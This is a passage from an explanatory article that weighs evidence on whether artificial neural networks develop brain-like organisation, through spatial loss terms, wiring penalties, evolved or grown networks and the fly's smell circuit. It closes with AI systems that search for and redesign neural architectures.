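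Removing the spatial term also nearly eliminated pinwheels in the TDANN but left the motion network with many more, probably because the two teams counted them differently. If neighbouring units prefer unrelated directions, the preferred direction will turn through a full circle around many points by chance. Margalit and colleagues excluded places where nearby units disagreed too much, whereas Gu and colleagues only smoothed the map lightly before counting. A pinwheel count is informative only if the map around the pinwheels is smooth. The motion network with the spatial term did have a smooth map, with most neighbouring units' preferred directions less than 20 degrees apart.

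Gu and colleagues describe the drawback of the map in terms of tuning rather than accuracy. The main peak of a typical unit's response was 61.5 degrees wide without the spatial term. A mild spatial penalty narrowed it to 49.7 degrees, but the penalty that gave the best map widened it to 68.2. With that penalty, units also began to respond weakly to motion opposite to their preferred direction, as neurons in macaque MT do.

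### A network without copied filters

Convolution makes maps harder to form because a change that suits one unit's neighbours also changes every other copy of its filter. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2023) describes the All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN), in which every unit has its own weights, as every neuron has its own synapses. Its spatial term penalises differences in neighbouring units' incoming weights rather than in their responses.

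They trained the network to name objects from 565 categories. An orientation map appeared in the first layer, and clusters for faces, places and tools in the last. The same network without the spatial term had neither, and nor did a convolutional network of the same size. (Lu and colleagues trained only two networks without the term, compared with ten All-TNNs.)

In the All-TNN, units near the centre of the picture preferred a wide variety of angles, while those towards the edges had more uniform preferences. When Lu and colleagues disabled the half of the units in the most uniform regions, the network kept 91% of its accuracy, compared with 58% when they disabled the half in the most varied regions. They compare this pattern with cortical magnification, the large share of V1 that handles the centre of gaze. The comparison is loose, because V1 has more cells for the centre, whereas the All-TNN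 has the same number of units for every part of the picture. Neither the architecture nor the loss favoured the centre, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the photographs, in which the informative part is usually in the middle.

The layout also affected the All-TNN's behaviour. Thirty people tried to identify objects flashed for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions. They did better when an object appeared where it usually does in photographs, and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with how often the object appears at that position. The correlation was 0.45 for the All-TNN and 0.23 for the convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. Lu and colleagues do not compare the networks' overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the maps reduce it.

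### Clusters for language

All these vision networks borrow something from the visual cortex, even if only the idea of a small receptive field. The transformer doesn't, so it is a better test of whether a spatial loss can produce cortical layout in an architecture without such features. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) built *TopoLM*, a small language model in the style of GPT-2, and arranged the 784 output units of each attention and feedforward layer on a 28 by 28 grid. They used the same spatial loss as Margalit and colleagues, apart from a factor of one half. They trained the model to predict the next word on 10 billion tokens of text, and trained a control on the same text without the spatial loss ($\alpha = 0$).

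Each layer had its own random arrangement of units. Without this precaution, the model lowered the spatial loss by simply passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

Rathi and colleagues looked for the model's counterpart of the human language network with the test neuroscientists use, comparing responses to 160 sentences with responses to 160 strings of nonsense words. Units that preferred sentences formed several clusters, and most of the clusters responded alike to other kinds of text, as the language areas do in people. Unlike the brain's language areas, however, the clusters did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and neither did the control.

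Units that preferred nouns or verbs were more clustered in TopoLM than in the control. Moran's I, a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1 with values near zero for a random scatter, was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the control. It was 0.96 in human brain scans, but a scanner blurs the signals of neighbouring neurons together. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the models in the same way, TopoLM rose to 0.81 and the control to 0.60, so a good part of the similarity to the scans comes from the blur. The clustering in TopoLM also depended on meaning. Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete nouns and verbs and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the control showed no such difference (0.11 and 0.12). The TopoLM result is consistent with an earlier study of people that found separate noun and verb responses for concrete words but not for abstract ones.

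| Test | TopoLM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Language tasks after further training (GLUE) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Prediction of brain activity (Brain-Score) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The spatial term made the model worse at grammar and slightly better at the other language tasks, perhaps because it discourages overfitting. It also made the model a little worse at predicting the next word, the task it was trained on (the loss was 3.075 with the term and 2.966 without it).

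*Topoformer* (2025) reports topographic organisation in another transformer, again without much loss of performance. The organisation comes from limiting which units can connect instead of penalising differences. When Rathi and colleagues tested the model, they found clusters that preferred sentences. Its map for nouns and verbs was very smooth, but few if any units reliably preferred either. Evidently, a spatial constraint produces a smooth map more easily than it produces a map of the right things.

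Training with the spatial term gave somewhat worse results on the training task in both the TDANN and TopoLM. Nothing in an ordinary network's loss offsets this, so more or better training on the task alone should not produce a map. Moving data around a chip takes energy, but the usual loss doesn't include that energy.

### Wiring inside a box

Keeping wires short should also affect which units connect. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks. Achterberg told the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge that weighing problem solving against resource use can help explain "why brains look like they do".

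A follow-up from the same group, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), sets out the method. One hundred units occupy a grid of 5 by 5 by 4 points in a box. The network sees a goal in one of four corners for 20 time steps, then nothing for ten, and then two options for another 20. It has to choose the option nearer the goal, so it must both remember and compare. The penalty is

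$$L_{\text{space}} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

The new factor $c_{ij}$, called communicability, measures how easily a signal can travel between the two units over all possible routes, with long routes counting for less. A connection is therefore penalised more if it is long or if the two units can already reach each other easily.

Networks trained this way still did the task well, and they became modular, with dense groups of units and few connections between the groups. They also became "small-world", which means that most connections are local but any unit can reach any other in a few steps. Both are well-known features of brains. Sheeran and colleagues compared these networks with others that were penalised for the total weight of their connections but not for distance. Those became modular too, though less so, which means that part of the effect comes from limiting connections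 at all, whatever their length. The same difference also appeared in networks of spiking units that learned to recognise spoken digits.

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, took positions for the units of a recurrent network from nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in mouse visual cortex. Other researchers had already recorded these neurons' activity and traced their wiring. The team trained eleven versions of the network on three tasks, and it learned better with real positions than with a regular grid. Starting weights derived from the recorded activity helped even more, but shuffling which neuron got which weights made no significant difference, so the benefit did not depend on each neuron's own role.

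Two of their results make the original finding look less like a simple effect of wire length. Networks with the distance penalty but not the communicability factor did not become small-world. The version with the highest accuracy on all three tasks used a modified communicability term and became only weakly modular. Brain-like wiring was one of several good outcomes, and which one appeared depended on the exact form of the penalty.

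Later models include the geometry of the whole cortex. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that networks predicted people's fMRI activity only when they were spatially embedded with the brain's regions in their true places. Sevenster (2025), in *Cortically Embedded RNNs*, also placed units at real cortical locations and fed stimuli only to the primary sensory areas. Such models may well help to explain the brain, but they start with so much of its anatomy that they can't show whether an artificial network would develop the same organisation without it.

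### Does the penalty put in what researchers then find?

The obvious objection to all this work is that it is circular, because a loss that rewards neighbouring units for responding alike will tend to produce neighbours that do. Lu and colleagues concede that their spatial term may not be the mechanism that makes maps in real cortex smooth, and they hope that smooth maps will emerge without it.

The objection is right about smoothness and clustering, which nearly restate the penalty. It is less convincing about pinwheels. Gu and colleagues call pinwheels indispensable for covering every direction within a small patch of cortex, but parallel stripes would do that as well. If the preferred angle turned steadily from left to right and stayed constant from top to bottom, the map would be smooth and complete but have no pinwheels. So the penalty doesn't logically require pinwheels, or any particular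 density of them. It also contains nothing about faces, the centre of the picture or the difference between concrete and abstract words. Margalit and colleagues also estimated the length of fibre needed to connect active units in successive layers, and it fell as $\alpha$ rose, although their loss applies only within layers. The fact that one simple rule produces this many features that nobody specified is real evidence that it captures something about cortex.

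However, Margalit and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by comparing the results with brain data, including pinwheel density, so some of the features were partly due to tuning. In their favour, a single value did well on most of the comparisons, in both an early and a late visual area.

They also arranged the units in advance, because with the copied filters a random layout would almost certainly have made a smooth map impossible. They first trained an ordinary network, showed it striped patterns and swapped units within small neighbourhoods so that units with similar responses ended up close together. Then they fixed the positions, erased all the weights and trained the network again. They liken the stripes to the waves of activity that cross the retina before birth, but they also later used stripes to test for an orientation map. Networks that apparently kept these positions but had no spatial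 term scored about 0.3 for smoothness. Randomly arranged, untrained networks scored about 0.03, so the sorting probably supplied some of the map.

Sorting can't be the whole explanation, because the All-TNN formed orientation maps without it and TopoLM's units had random positions. *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* reports that networks penalised for differences in weights, as the All-TNN is, formed orderly maps of the visual field without a separate sorting step, while networks penalised for differences in activity did not.

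A fairer test would fix $\alpha$ beforehand and look for a feature that played no part in choosing it, such as the stripes of cells in macaque V1 that favour one eye or the other. *Mutual Consistency of Multiple Visual Feature Maps Constrains Combined Map Topology* (Liu and Robinson, 2021) describes how these stripes fit together with the orientation map. Most pinwheels lie near the middle of a stripe, and lines of equal orientation cross the borders between stripes almost at right angles. The vision models above learn from single pictures, as if they had one eye. Training one on pairs of pictures, one for each eye, would show whether the same rule produces the stripes and puts the pinwheels in the right places.

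In a doctoral thesis, Cortinovis found that topographic models reproduce some of the organisation on the underside of the human visual cortex, where the layout follows objects' shape and whether they are alive. The models consistently fail to reproduce the organisation on the side of the brain, where the layout follows the actions that objects are used for. A spatial term can only arrange features that a network has learned, and these networks learned from pictures, without handling objects.

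## Networks whose structure is evolved or grown

In nearly all the experiments so far, an engineer fixed the architecture and training changed only the weights. A brain's wiring comes from evolution, growth in the embryo and later activity, which adds some connections and removes others. Researchers have imitated each of these processes in artificial networks. If cortical structure is a good solution that a search can reach, some of it might appear when the wiring can change too.

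### Evolving a rule for wiring

An evolutionary search creates many variants of a network, tests each on a task, keeps the best, and alters copies of them at random. A search that stored every connection separately would need an enormous list, which is the difficulty Zador raised about the genome. HyperNEAT, a method from the late 2000s, evolves a short rule for wiring instead:

1. The researcher gives every neuron coordinates, for instance on a grid that matches a game board.
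2. A small network $g$ serves as the genome. It takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, $w_{ij} = g(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$.
3. The program applies $g$ to every pair of neurons, which produces the full network, and scores that network on the task.
4. The program copies the best rules with small random changes, sometimes adding a unit or connection to $g$, and returns to step 3.

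If $g$ is large only for positions that are close together, every neuron connects to its neighbours, so one short rule specifies thousands of connections. In *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities*, Gauci and Stanley justify using coordinates by citing the visual cortex's map of the visual field, which lets local connections exploit the tendency of nearby things in the world to belong together.

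Gauci and Stanley later used HyperNEAT to evolve networks that play checkers (*Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2010). Topographic maps with symmetries and regular patterns evolved spontaneously. The players that coped best with new situations had smoother, more continuous connection patterns than the others.

Some of this smoothness comes from the method. The rule computes weights from positions, so it easily produces gradual changes across the grid, and neighbouring squares on a checkers board are related. The link between smoothness and general ability is more informative, because the method could also have produced smooth networks that played badly. But these are maps only in the loose sense that connections follow position, so they are not evidence for anything as specific as pinwheels.

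### Growing a network from one cell

HyperNEAT's rule specifies the finished network all at once, whereas an embryo's brain grows cell by cell, with each cell responding only to its surroundings. Raghavan and Thomson (2019) imitated this kind of growth in *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise*.

Their program starts with a single cell on a surface and repeatedly picks a cell at random. A young cell divides sideways if it has fewer than three others nearby, which gradually fills the lower layer. A cell that has reached a set age divides upwards, sending one of its two daughters to an upper layer, unless a near neighbour has already divided this way. The rules work without a central plan, and growth levels off when the space is full.

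Meanwhile, the cells in the lower layer begin to interact. Each excites others up to two units away and inhibits those more than four units away. With some random noise, this makes waves of activity travel across the layer, like the waves that cross an animal's retina before its eyes open. The upper cells compete to respond to each wave, and only the winner learns:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \eta\, a_i\, y_j$$

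Here $a_i$ is 1 if lower cell $i$ is firing and 0 if it isn't, $y_j$ is the response of the winning upper cell, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The program then rescales the winner's weights so that their average stays the same.

Suppose the winner has four inputs with weights of 0.25 each, and a wave covers the first two. If those two weights each grow by 0.25, the weights become 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and rescaling gives about 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17. The cell now responds more strongly to waves in that place, so it will probably win there again. After many waves, each upper cell takes its input from one compact patch of the lower layer.

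The patches covered the layer, and more than 95% of the lower cells belonged to a patch. When Raghavan and Thomson disabled some of the lower cells, the patches formed again without them. Larger waves produced larger patches.

Engineers also build compact patches into convolutional networks by hand, so a few local rules reproduced part of a successful human design. Raghavan and Thomson then attached a simple classifier and tested 11 grown networks on handwritten digits. The grown networks got 90% right, networks with hand-made patches 90.5%, and networks with random connections 88%. Local wiring evidently helps little on this task, so the task is a weak test of whether growth produces useful structure.

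The patches came from the shape of the waves, which Raghavan and Thomson had copied from biology, and the growth process did not respond to the task. They also modelled the connection from the retina to the thalamus, which is outside the neocortex. The mature cortex has many maps in a row. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) suggest that these arise by repetition, with each sensory area passing a mirror image of its map to the next. If they are right, a growth program might need few extra rules to produce a chain of maps, though Raghavan and Thomson grew only one map.

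### Rewiring through activity

Connections in a living brain continue to appear and disappear after the cells are in place. Tosi and Beggs (2017), in *Cortical Circuits from Scratch*, modelled this with a network called MANA. It has 924 neurons at random positions in a box, some excitatory and some inhibitory, which communicate in brief pulses, or spikes. Another 100 neurons feed it sequences of words from a toy grammar, coded as spikes. The connections among the 924 start out so weak that they have practically no effect, and several processes then act on them together:

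- An excitatory connection gets stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Inhibitory connections follow a different timing rule.
- Every neuron has a target firing rate. It becomes harder to excite when it fires above the target and easier when it fires below.
- The target itself moves. Input neurons that fire more slowly than the receiving neuron push its target up, and those that fire faster push it down, so that neurons don't all settle at the same rate.
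- Each neuron has a limit on its total input, which depends on its target.
- Every five seconds of simulated time, the program deletes some of the weakest connections, mostly where neurons have many, and adds new ones, mostly between neurons that are close together. A new connection lasts only if activity strengthens it.

For excitatory connections, the timing rule changes the weight in proportion to

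$$5.1\,e^{-t/25} \;\text{ (sender first)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad -0.9\,e^{-t/100} \;\text{ (sender second)}$$

where $t$ is the gap in milliseconds. A gap of 25 milliseconds therefore strengthens the connection by 1.9 units in the first case and weakens it by 0.7 in the second. The rule favours connections that may have helped to make the receiving neuron fire.

Tosi and Beggs ran 40 such networks and compared them with recordings from rodents. A few neurons fired often and most fired rarely, as in the cortex, but Tosi and Beggs had chosen the rule for moving targets so that it would produce that distribution. Other similarities were not built in so directly. Most connections were weak and a few were very strong. Neurons that fired often received more excitatory connections than those that fired rarely, but not stronger ones, and proportionally less inhibition, as in mice. Certain patterns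 of connection among three neurons were more common than expected by chance, and largely the same patterns are unusually common in the visual cortex of rats. The networks also had hubs with many connections, which tended to connect to one another.

The excitatory neurons also separated into three groups. The first received the outside input and passed signals to the second, which passed them to the third. The second group had the most outgoing connections. Tosi and Beggs compare this with the division of labour between cortical layers, such as the route from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3. The comparison is loose for the same reason as the one with the three stations in bird brains, and also because the groups are defined by their connections and don't form layers in space.

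MANA probably resembles cortical circuitry more closely than any of the trained networks described so far, but it was also more like the cortex to begin with. Tosi and Beggs gave it excitatory and inhibitory cells and took most of its learning rules from experiments on neurons. The moving target has no known counterpart in the brain, but it strongly affected the results. When they fixed the targets at a similar range of values instead, busy neurons no longer received clearly less inhibition, and nearly all neurons kept some outside input. They report no test of the networks on a task, so the model is evidence that brain-like rules can produce brain-like wiring, but not that a search for good performance would find those rules or that wiring.

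#### A model that did not produce cortical areas

All the neurons of one type in MANA follow the same rules, so the model does not explain why cortical areas differ under the microscope. An earlier and much simpler model has the same limitation. Gafarov (2006), in *Self-wiring in neural nets of point-like cortical neurons*, simulated 27 neurons, each either on or off, in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. Active neurons released a chemical that spread and decayed. The growing tips of inactive neurons' fibres moved towards higher concentrations, and a fibre that reached another neuron formed a connection. The connection was excitatory if the target neuron was active at that moment, and inhibitory otherwise.

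Gafarov stimulated initially unconnected model neurons in a planned order, which led them to form a circuit that kept oscillating without further input. But he concluded that such a model "fails to reproduce cytoarchitectural differences", meaning differences between areas in the types and arrangement of their cells. He attributed this to the model neurons' lack of realistically shaped branches.

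The conclusion is reasonable, but the simulation hardly tests it. Twenty-seven identical points can't differ in cell type or shape, however they connect, and Gafarov did not compare the results with particular areas. Powell and colleagues found that cortical areas in young ferrets start with similar patterns of activity, so it might make sense to start a model with uniform tissue. The model would then need cells that can develop in different ways, and different inputs to cause those differences. An ordinary artificial network has only one or two kinds of unit, and training doesn't create new ones.

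### A network that learned the fly's smell circuit

The best evidence that a task can produce a known biological circuit comes from the sense of smell. In a fruit fly, each sensory neuron carries one of about 50 types of odour receptor. All the neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same small cluster, called a glomerulus. Projection neurons, which mostly collect signals from one glomerulus each, connect to a much larger set of Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives a seemingly random handful of inputs.

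Mice have a very similar circuit layout, with the olfactory cortex in place of the Kenyon cells. Yet the two lineages separated at least 500 million years ago, their receptor genes belong to unrelated families, and their circuits develop in different ways.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, built a network with 500 sensory neurons, 50 projection neurons and 2,500 Kenyon cells. At the start, every sensory neuron carried all 50 receptors, and every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer with random strength. They trained the network by gradient descent to sort a million artificial odours, each a list of 50 receptor activities, into 100 classes. Each class had two reference odours, and an odour belonged to the class of its nearest reference, so one class could include quite different smells.

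After training, the network classified about 75% of new odours correctly, compared with 1% by chance, and most of its connections had shrunk almost to nothing. Each sensory neuron had kept one receptor, and each projection neuron took its input from sensory neurons with the same receptor, as in a glomerulus. The Kenyon cells averaged three to seven inputs each, depending on the training settings, with no detectable pattern in which inputs they received. The average in the fly is about six, and Guangyu Robert Yang, who led the work, says in Michalowski (2021), *Artificial networks learn to smell like the brain*, that the network's number is about six as well.

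The team had set the size of each layer to match the fly, so they also tried a version in which training determined how many neurons were strongly active at each step after the first. It used a single pool of 2,500 neurons three times in succession, and the odour activated 500 of them at the first step. After training, about 50 were strongly active at the second step and nearly all 2,500 at the third, close to the fly's proportions. With a fourth step, the network mostly copied the small middle stage and then expanded as before.

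This is a much more specific match than "input, integration, output", and it concerns wiring, where evidence for convergence is otherwise scarce. But it depended on a biological constraint. Wang and colleagues allowed only positive weights between sensory and projection neurons, because the real connections are excitatory. When they also allowed negative weights, the glomeruli did not form, and accuracy stayed the same. The task can therefore be done equally well with or without glomeruli. Ordinary artificial networks can have weights of either sign, so training them on this task would not favour the fly's wiring.

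The number of inputs per Kenyon cell also depended on the details of the task. Wang and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of receptor types, $N$, and measured the average number of inputs, $K$. For networks that learned a fixed set of classes, and for networks that had to keep learning new ones, they found

$$K_{\text{fixed}} \approx 0.37\,N^{0.82} \qquad K_{\text{new}} \approx 2.84\,N^{0.12}$$

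A mouse has about 1,000 receptor types, so the formulas for the two tasks predict about 106 and 7 inputs. Estimates from real mice are between 40 and 100, much closer to the first prediction. For a fly, the two formulas give similar predictions, so the match at six inputs can't show which task the circuit evolved for.

A newer study, which John (2026) describes in *New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species*, used no classes. Researchers at Harvard started with randomly wired model circuits and trained them to pass on as much information about odours as possible. The models again developed sensory neurons with one receptor each and glomeruli that each served one type of neuron. The receptors also came to respond to many different molecules, as real ones do. One model reproduced features of the 21 receptor types of fruit fly larvae, including the range of their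 sensitivities.

The same approach may explain an exception, the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, in which some sensory neurons carry several types of receptor. According to the theory, mixing receptors can be efficient when certain odour molecules usually occur together, or when receptors detect much the same things. So a change in the odours an animal encounters could change the best wiring, even for the same sense.

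### Ordered maps for sight, scattered wiring for smell

V1 has an orderly map of the visual field, but the olfactory cortex has no comparable map of smells. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* that the two kinds of organisation suit different kinds of information, and that mammalian evolution has involved a trade-off between them.

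They began with measurements of brain structures in 182 mammal species from ten groups. Larger brains have larger parts, so they first worked out how big each part should be for a given size of the brain's core (the brainstem and some other central structures):

$$\ln V = \alpha + \beta \ln V_{\text{core}}$$

The slope $\beta$ was 1.40 for the neocortex and 0.66 for the olfactory system. If the core doubles in volume, the neocortex should be about 2.6 times as large and the olfactory system about 1.6 times. Imam and colleagues then looked at how far each species departed from these expectations.

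Species with an unusually large olfactory system tended to have an unusually small neocortex (a correlation of −0.63) and an unusually large hippocampus (0.46). In the nine-banded armadillo, the olfactory system is 1.5 times its expected size, the hippocampus is twice its expected size, and the neocortex is 2.8 times smaller than expected. These correlations don't correct for shared ancestry, although an earlier study of much of the same data did.

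We would expect an animal that depends on smell to have a large olfactory system, but it is less clear why its hippocampus should also be large, since the hippocampus combines information from all the senses. Imam and colleagues suggest that the two structures are wired in a similar way. In both, each cell receives inputs scattered over a wide area, whereas cells in sensory neocortex receive inputs from small neighbouring regions.

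#### Laying out a trained network

To test this idea, they took networks already trained on photographs, speech, touch signals from a sensor glove, and artificial odours. The odour network was the one from Wang and colleagues. A fifth network, modelled on the hippocampus, had learned relations such as who ranks above whom in a group. The units of these networks have no positions, so Imam and colleagues arranged their activity on a flat sheet with a self-organising map, a method that the engineer Teuvo Kohonen developed in the early 1980s:

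1. Create a sheet of 25 by 25 map units with random weights.
2. Activate one small part of the trained network's input, such as a patch of pixels or a single odour receptor, and record the resulting pattern of activity, $a$.
3. Find the map unit that responds most strongly to $a$.
4. Change the weights of that unit and its neighbours on the sheet so that they respond more alike.
5. Repeat 100,000 times with different parts of the input.

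In the standard version of step 4, each map unit $k$ changes its weights by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\, h_k\,(a - w_k)$$

where $h_k$ is largest for the winning unit and falls with distance from it. Neighbours on the sheet therefore end up with similar weights, much as a spatial loss makes neighbouring units respond alike.

Imam and colleagues then scored order by comparing the preferred input locations of adjacent map units. If those locations were on average a tenth as far apart as in a random arrangement, the score would be about 0.9. They also measured how compact each unit's input region was.

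| Sense | Order of the map | Compactness of input regions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Touch | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Hearing | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Smell | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The network for relations gave a fractured map like the one for smell, with units that drew on scattered inputs.

These scores show that the activity of the vision, touch and hearing networks can be laid out smoothly in the order of their inputs. They don't show that the trained networks developed maps, because the self-organising map created the sheet and pulled neighbours together afterwards, without changing the networks. The low score for smell nearly follows from the data. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, but the 50 receptors in the artificial odours have no natural order for a map to preserve, since renumbering them wouldn't change the task.

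Another worry is that engineers built local connections into the vision, touch and hearing networks, so Imam and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with every unit initially connected to every input. Those trained on images, touch and sound still developed local connections, while those trained on odours developed scattered ones. When they forced local connections on the original odour network before training, its performance fell sharply, and the same change made the network for relations much worse at generalising. These controls are better evidence than the maps because they compare wiring that training produced and test what happens when the wiring is wrong for the task.

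The wiring that works best therefore depends on the information a network has to process. Similar training produced local connections, like those in sensory neocortex, when neighbouring inputs were related, and scattered connections, like those in olfactory cortex, when they weren't. There is thus no reason to expect a powerful learning system to develop the neocortex's orderly maps if neighbouring inputs are unrelated in most of its data. Even for a system trained on images and sound, this explanation covers only part of the neocortex. Imam and colleagues modelled the first sensory areas, whose maps follow the order of inputs from the eye, ear or skin. Much of planning also depends on the neocortex, but it has no sensory surface to provide such an order.

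#### Trading one kind of wiring for the other

In a final experiment, Imam and colleagues simulated the evolutionary trade-off. Each artificial brain had five subnetworks. Those for vision, touch and hearing had local connections, and those for smell and memory had scattered ones. A movable boundary divided the units between these two groups, and the subnetworks within each group shared its units equally.

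The search started with 50 of these brains and ran for 50 generations. In each generation, the program trained every subnetwork by gradient descent and scored the whole brain on two senses only:

$$F = s\,P_{\text{vision}} + (1-s)\,P_{\text{smell}}$$

$P$ is performance, and $s$ sets how much vision matters. The 25 best brains survived, and the program added 25 new ones with boundaries close to those of the best. When $s$ was low, smell and memory gained units together while vision, touch and hearing lost them, as in the mammal data. Memory grew even though it never affected the score.

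But most of the pattern follows from the set-up. Suppose there are 1,000 units, with 200 in each subnetwork. If the boundary moves so that the scattered side has 600, smell and memory get 300 each, and vision, touch and hearing get about 133 each. Whatever moves the boundary, memory must grow whenever smell does and the other three must shrink, so selection determined only the direction in which the boundary moved.

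Imam and colleagues argue that the simulation shows one adjustable boundary could be enough to explain how these parts vary across mammals, and it supports that limited claim. It doesn't test whether selection would arrive at the two kinds of wiring, because every brain in the simulation had both from the first generation. To test that, the search would have to vary each subnetwork's wiring as well as its size.

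## AI systems that redesign AI systems

Simulated evolution changes a network at random and keeps the changes that work. A large language model can make changes deliberately by reading earlier results and proposing a modification, then writing the code and running the test. If any good search would eventually reach the organisation of the neocortex, AI systems that design AI systems might reach it too.

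### What a system can change about itself

People use "self-improvement" for very different things, from revising a draft answer to doing AI research without supervision, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out. Three kinds matter for a comparison with the neocortex:

- A model can change its weights, for instance by training on data that it generated itself. This can alter what the network represents and which units do which work, but not its architecture.
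- An agent (a language model together with a program that lets it use tools) can rewrite that program. The network itself stays the same.
- A system can design the architecture of its successor, or its own architecture during training. In principle, this could make a network more like the neocortex in any respect, including its circuitry.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own agent code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. An agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version goes into an archive if it works and can still edit code, and any archived version can become the parent of the next.

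Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems that the agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. It had learned to edit particular lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model pick the best one. A different language model solved 59.5% of the problems with the modified code and 19% with the original. So the improvement was in the program around the network, and it made neither network more like a cortex. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, but that procedure is code too.

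Wen (2026) reviewed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making further ones. Studies have not yet established that this process reliably accelerates.

### Architecture search

A search for architectures repeats four steps:

1. Propose an architecture.
2. Train a network that uses it, usually a small one on a modest amount of data.
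3. Score the trained network.
4. Select the best designs as starting points for new proposals.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had one neural network design others, and rewarded it when those networks were accurate. In searches of that period, researchers supplied a menu of options, such as the size and number of filters, and the program could only combine what was on it. If the menu had no inhibitory units, no design could contain them. Language models loosen this limit because they can write new components as code. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), for example, a language model writes both the starting design and the menu, and a conventional algorithm then runs the search.

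#### ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better versions of linear attention without a fixed menu of options. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which it updates at every token, so the computation only doubles.

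The search started from a human design called DeltaNet and scored each new design with

$$F = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{tests}}) + J\right]$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in word prediction and on a set of language tests. The function $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no improvement. $J$ is another language model's score for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. DeltaNet itself gets $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3 = 0.48$. A design with 0.8 for prediction, 0.7 for the tests and 0.67 for $J$ gets 0.72.

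ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. It then tested about 150 of the best designs at 340 million weights, where 105 beat the existing human designs. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. (*ASI-Evolve*, a 2026 paper from the same group, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so its architecture result is not a second success. It does add training methods and data-cleaning procedures that AI found.)

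All five finalists send information along several paths, with gates (learned multipliers) that set how much each path contributes. Some paths handle nearby tokens and others handle distant ones. The best finalist removes the competition between paths, so short-range and long-range paths can be fully active together.

#### Sixteen agents and two memories

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search that used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Each copy received a briefing on a different field, such as the theory of filtering noisy signals or the management of computer caches. Over 80 rounds, the copies proposed changes to a human-made design called GDN2 and learned from the results. Separate reviewers, running on the same model, checked the proposals without knowing which copy had written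 them. Each design's score combined its performance on word prediction, common-sense questions and retrieving a fact from a long text.

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), has two memories. In simplified form, it predicts the value stored under a key $k$ as

$$\hat{v} = Sk + c$$

The matrix $S$ gives a different output for each key, and the vector $c$ adds the same context to every output. When the prediction is wrong, $c$ changes first and $S$ learns from the remaining error. If the prediction falls short by 10 and the change in $c$ makes up 4, $S$ has only 6 left to correct. An earlier version updated $S$ first, which improved word prediction but harmed retrieval. An agent with a different background then reversed the order.

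At 1.3 billion weights, CFDN did slightly better than three human designs in every category. It got 54.5% of the common-sense questions right, compared with 53.9% for the best of the three.

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents a day to search more widely. The agents produced 14 designs, some based on the transformer alone and others combining it with Mamba, a recurrent architecture. With a billion weights, these designs outperformed Meta's Llama 3.2.

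#### A network redesigned while it learns

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a network's internal activity during training, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and inserts small programs as new layers. A transformer trained on classical algorithms handled the problem sizes it was trained on but got only 33% right at the sizes in between. Adding layers of code raised this to 79%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model from China, then acted as the agent for its own redesign, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

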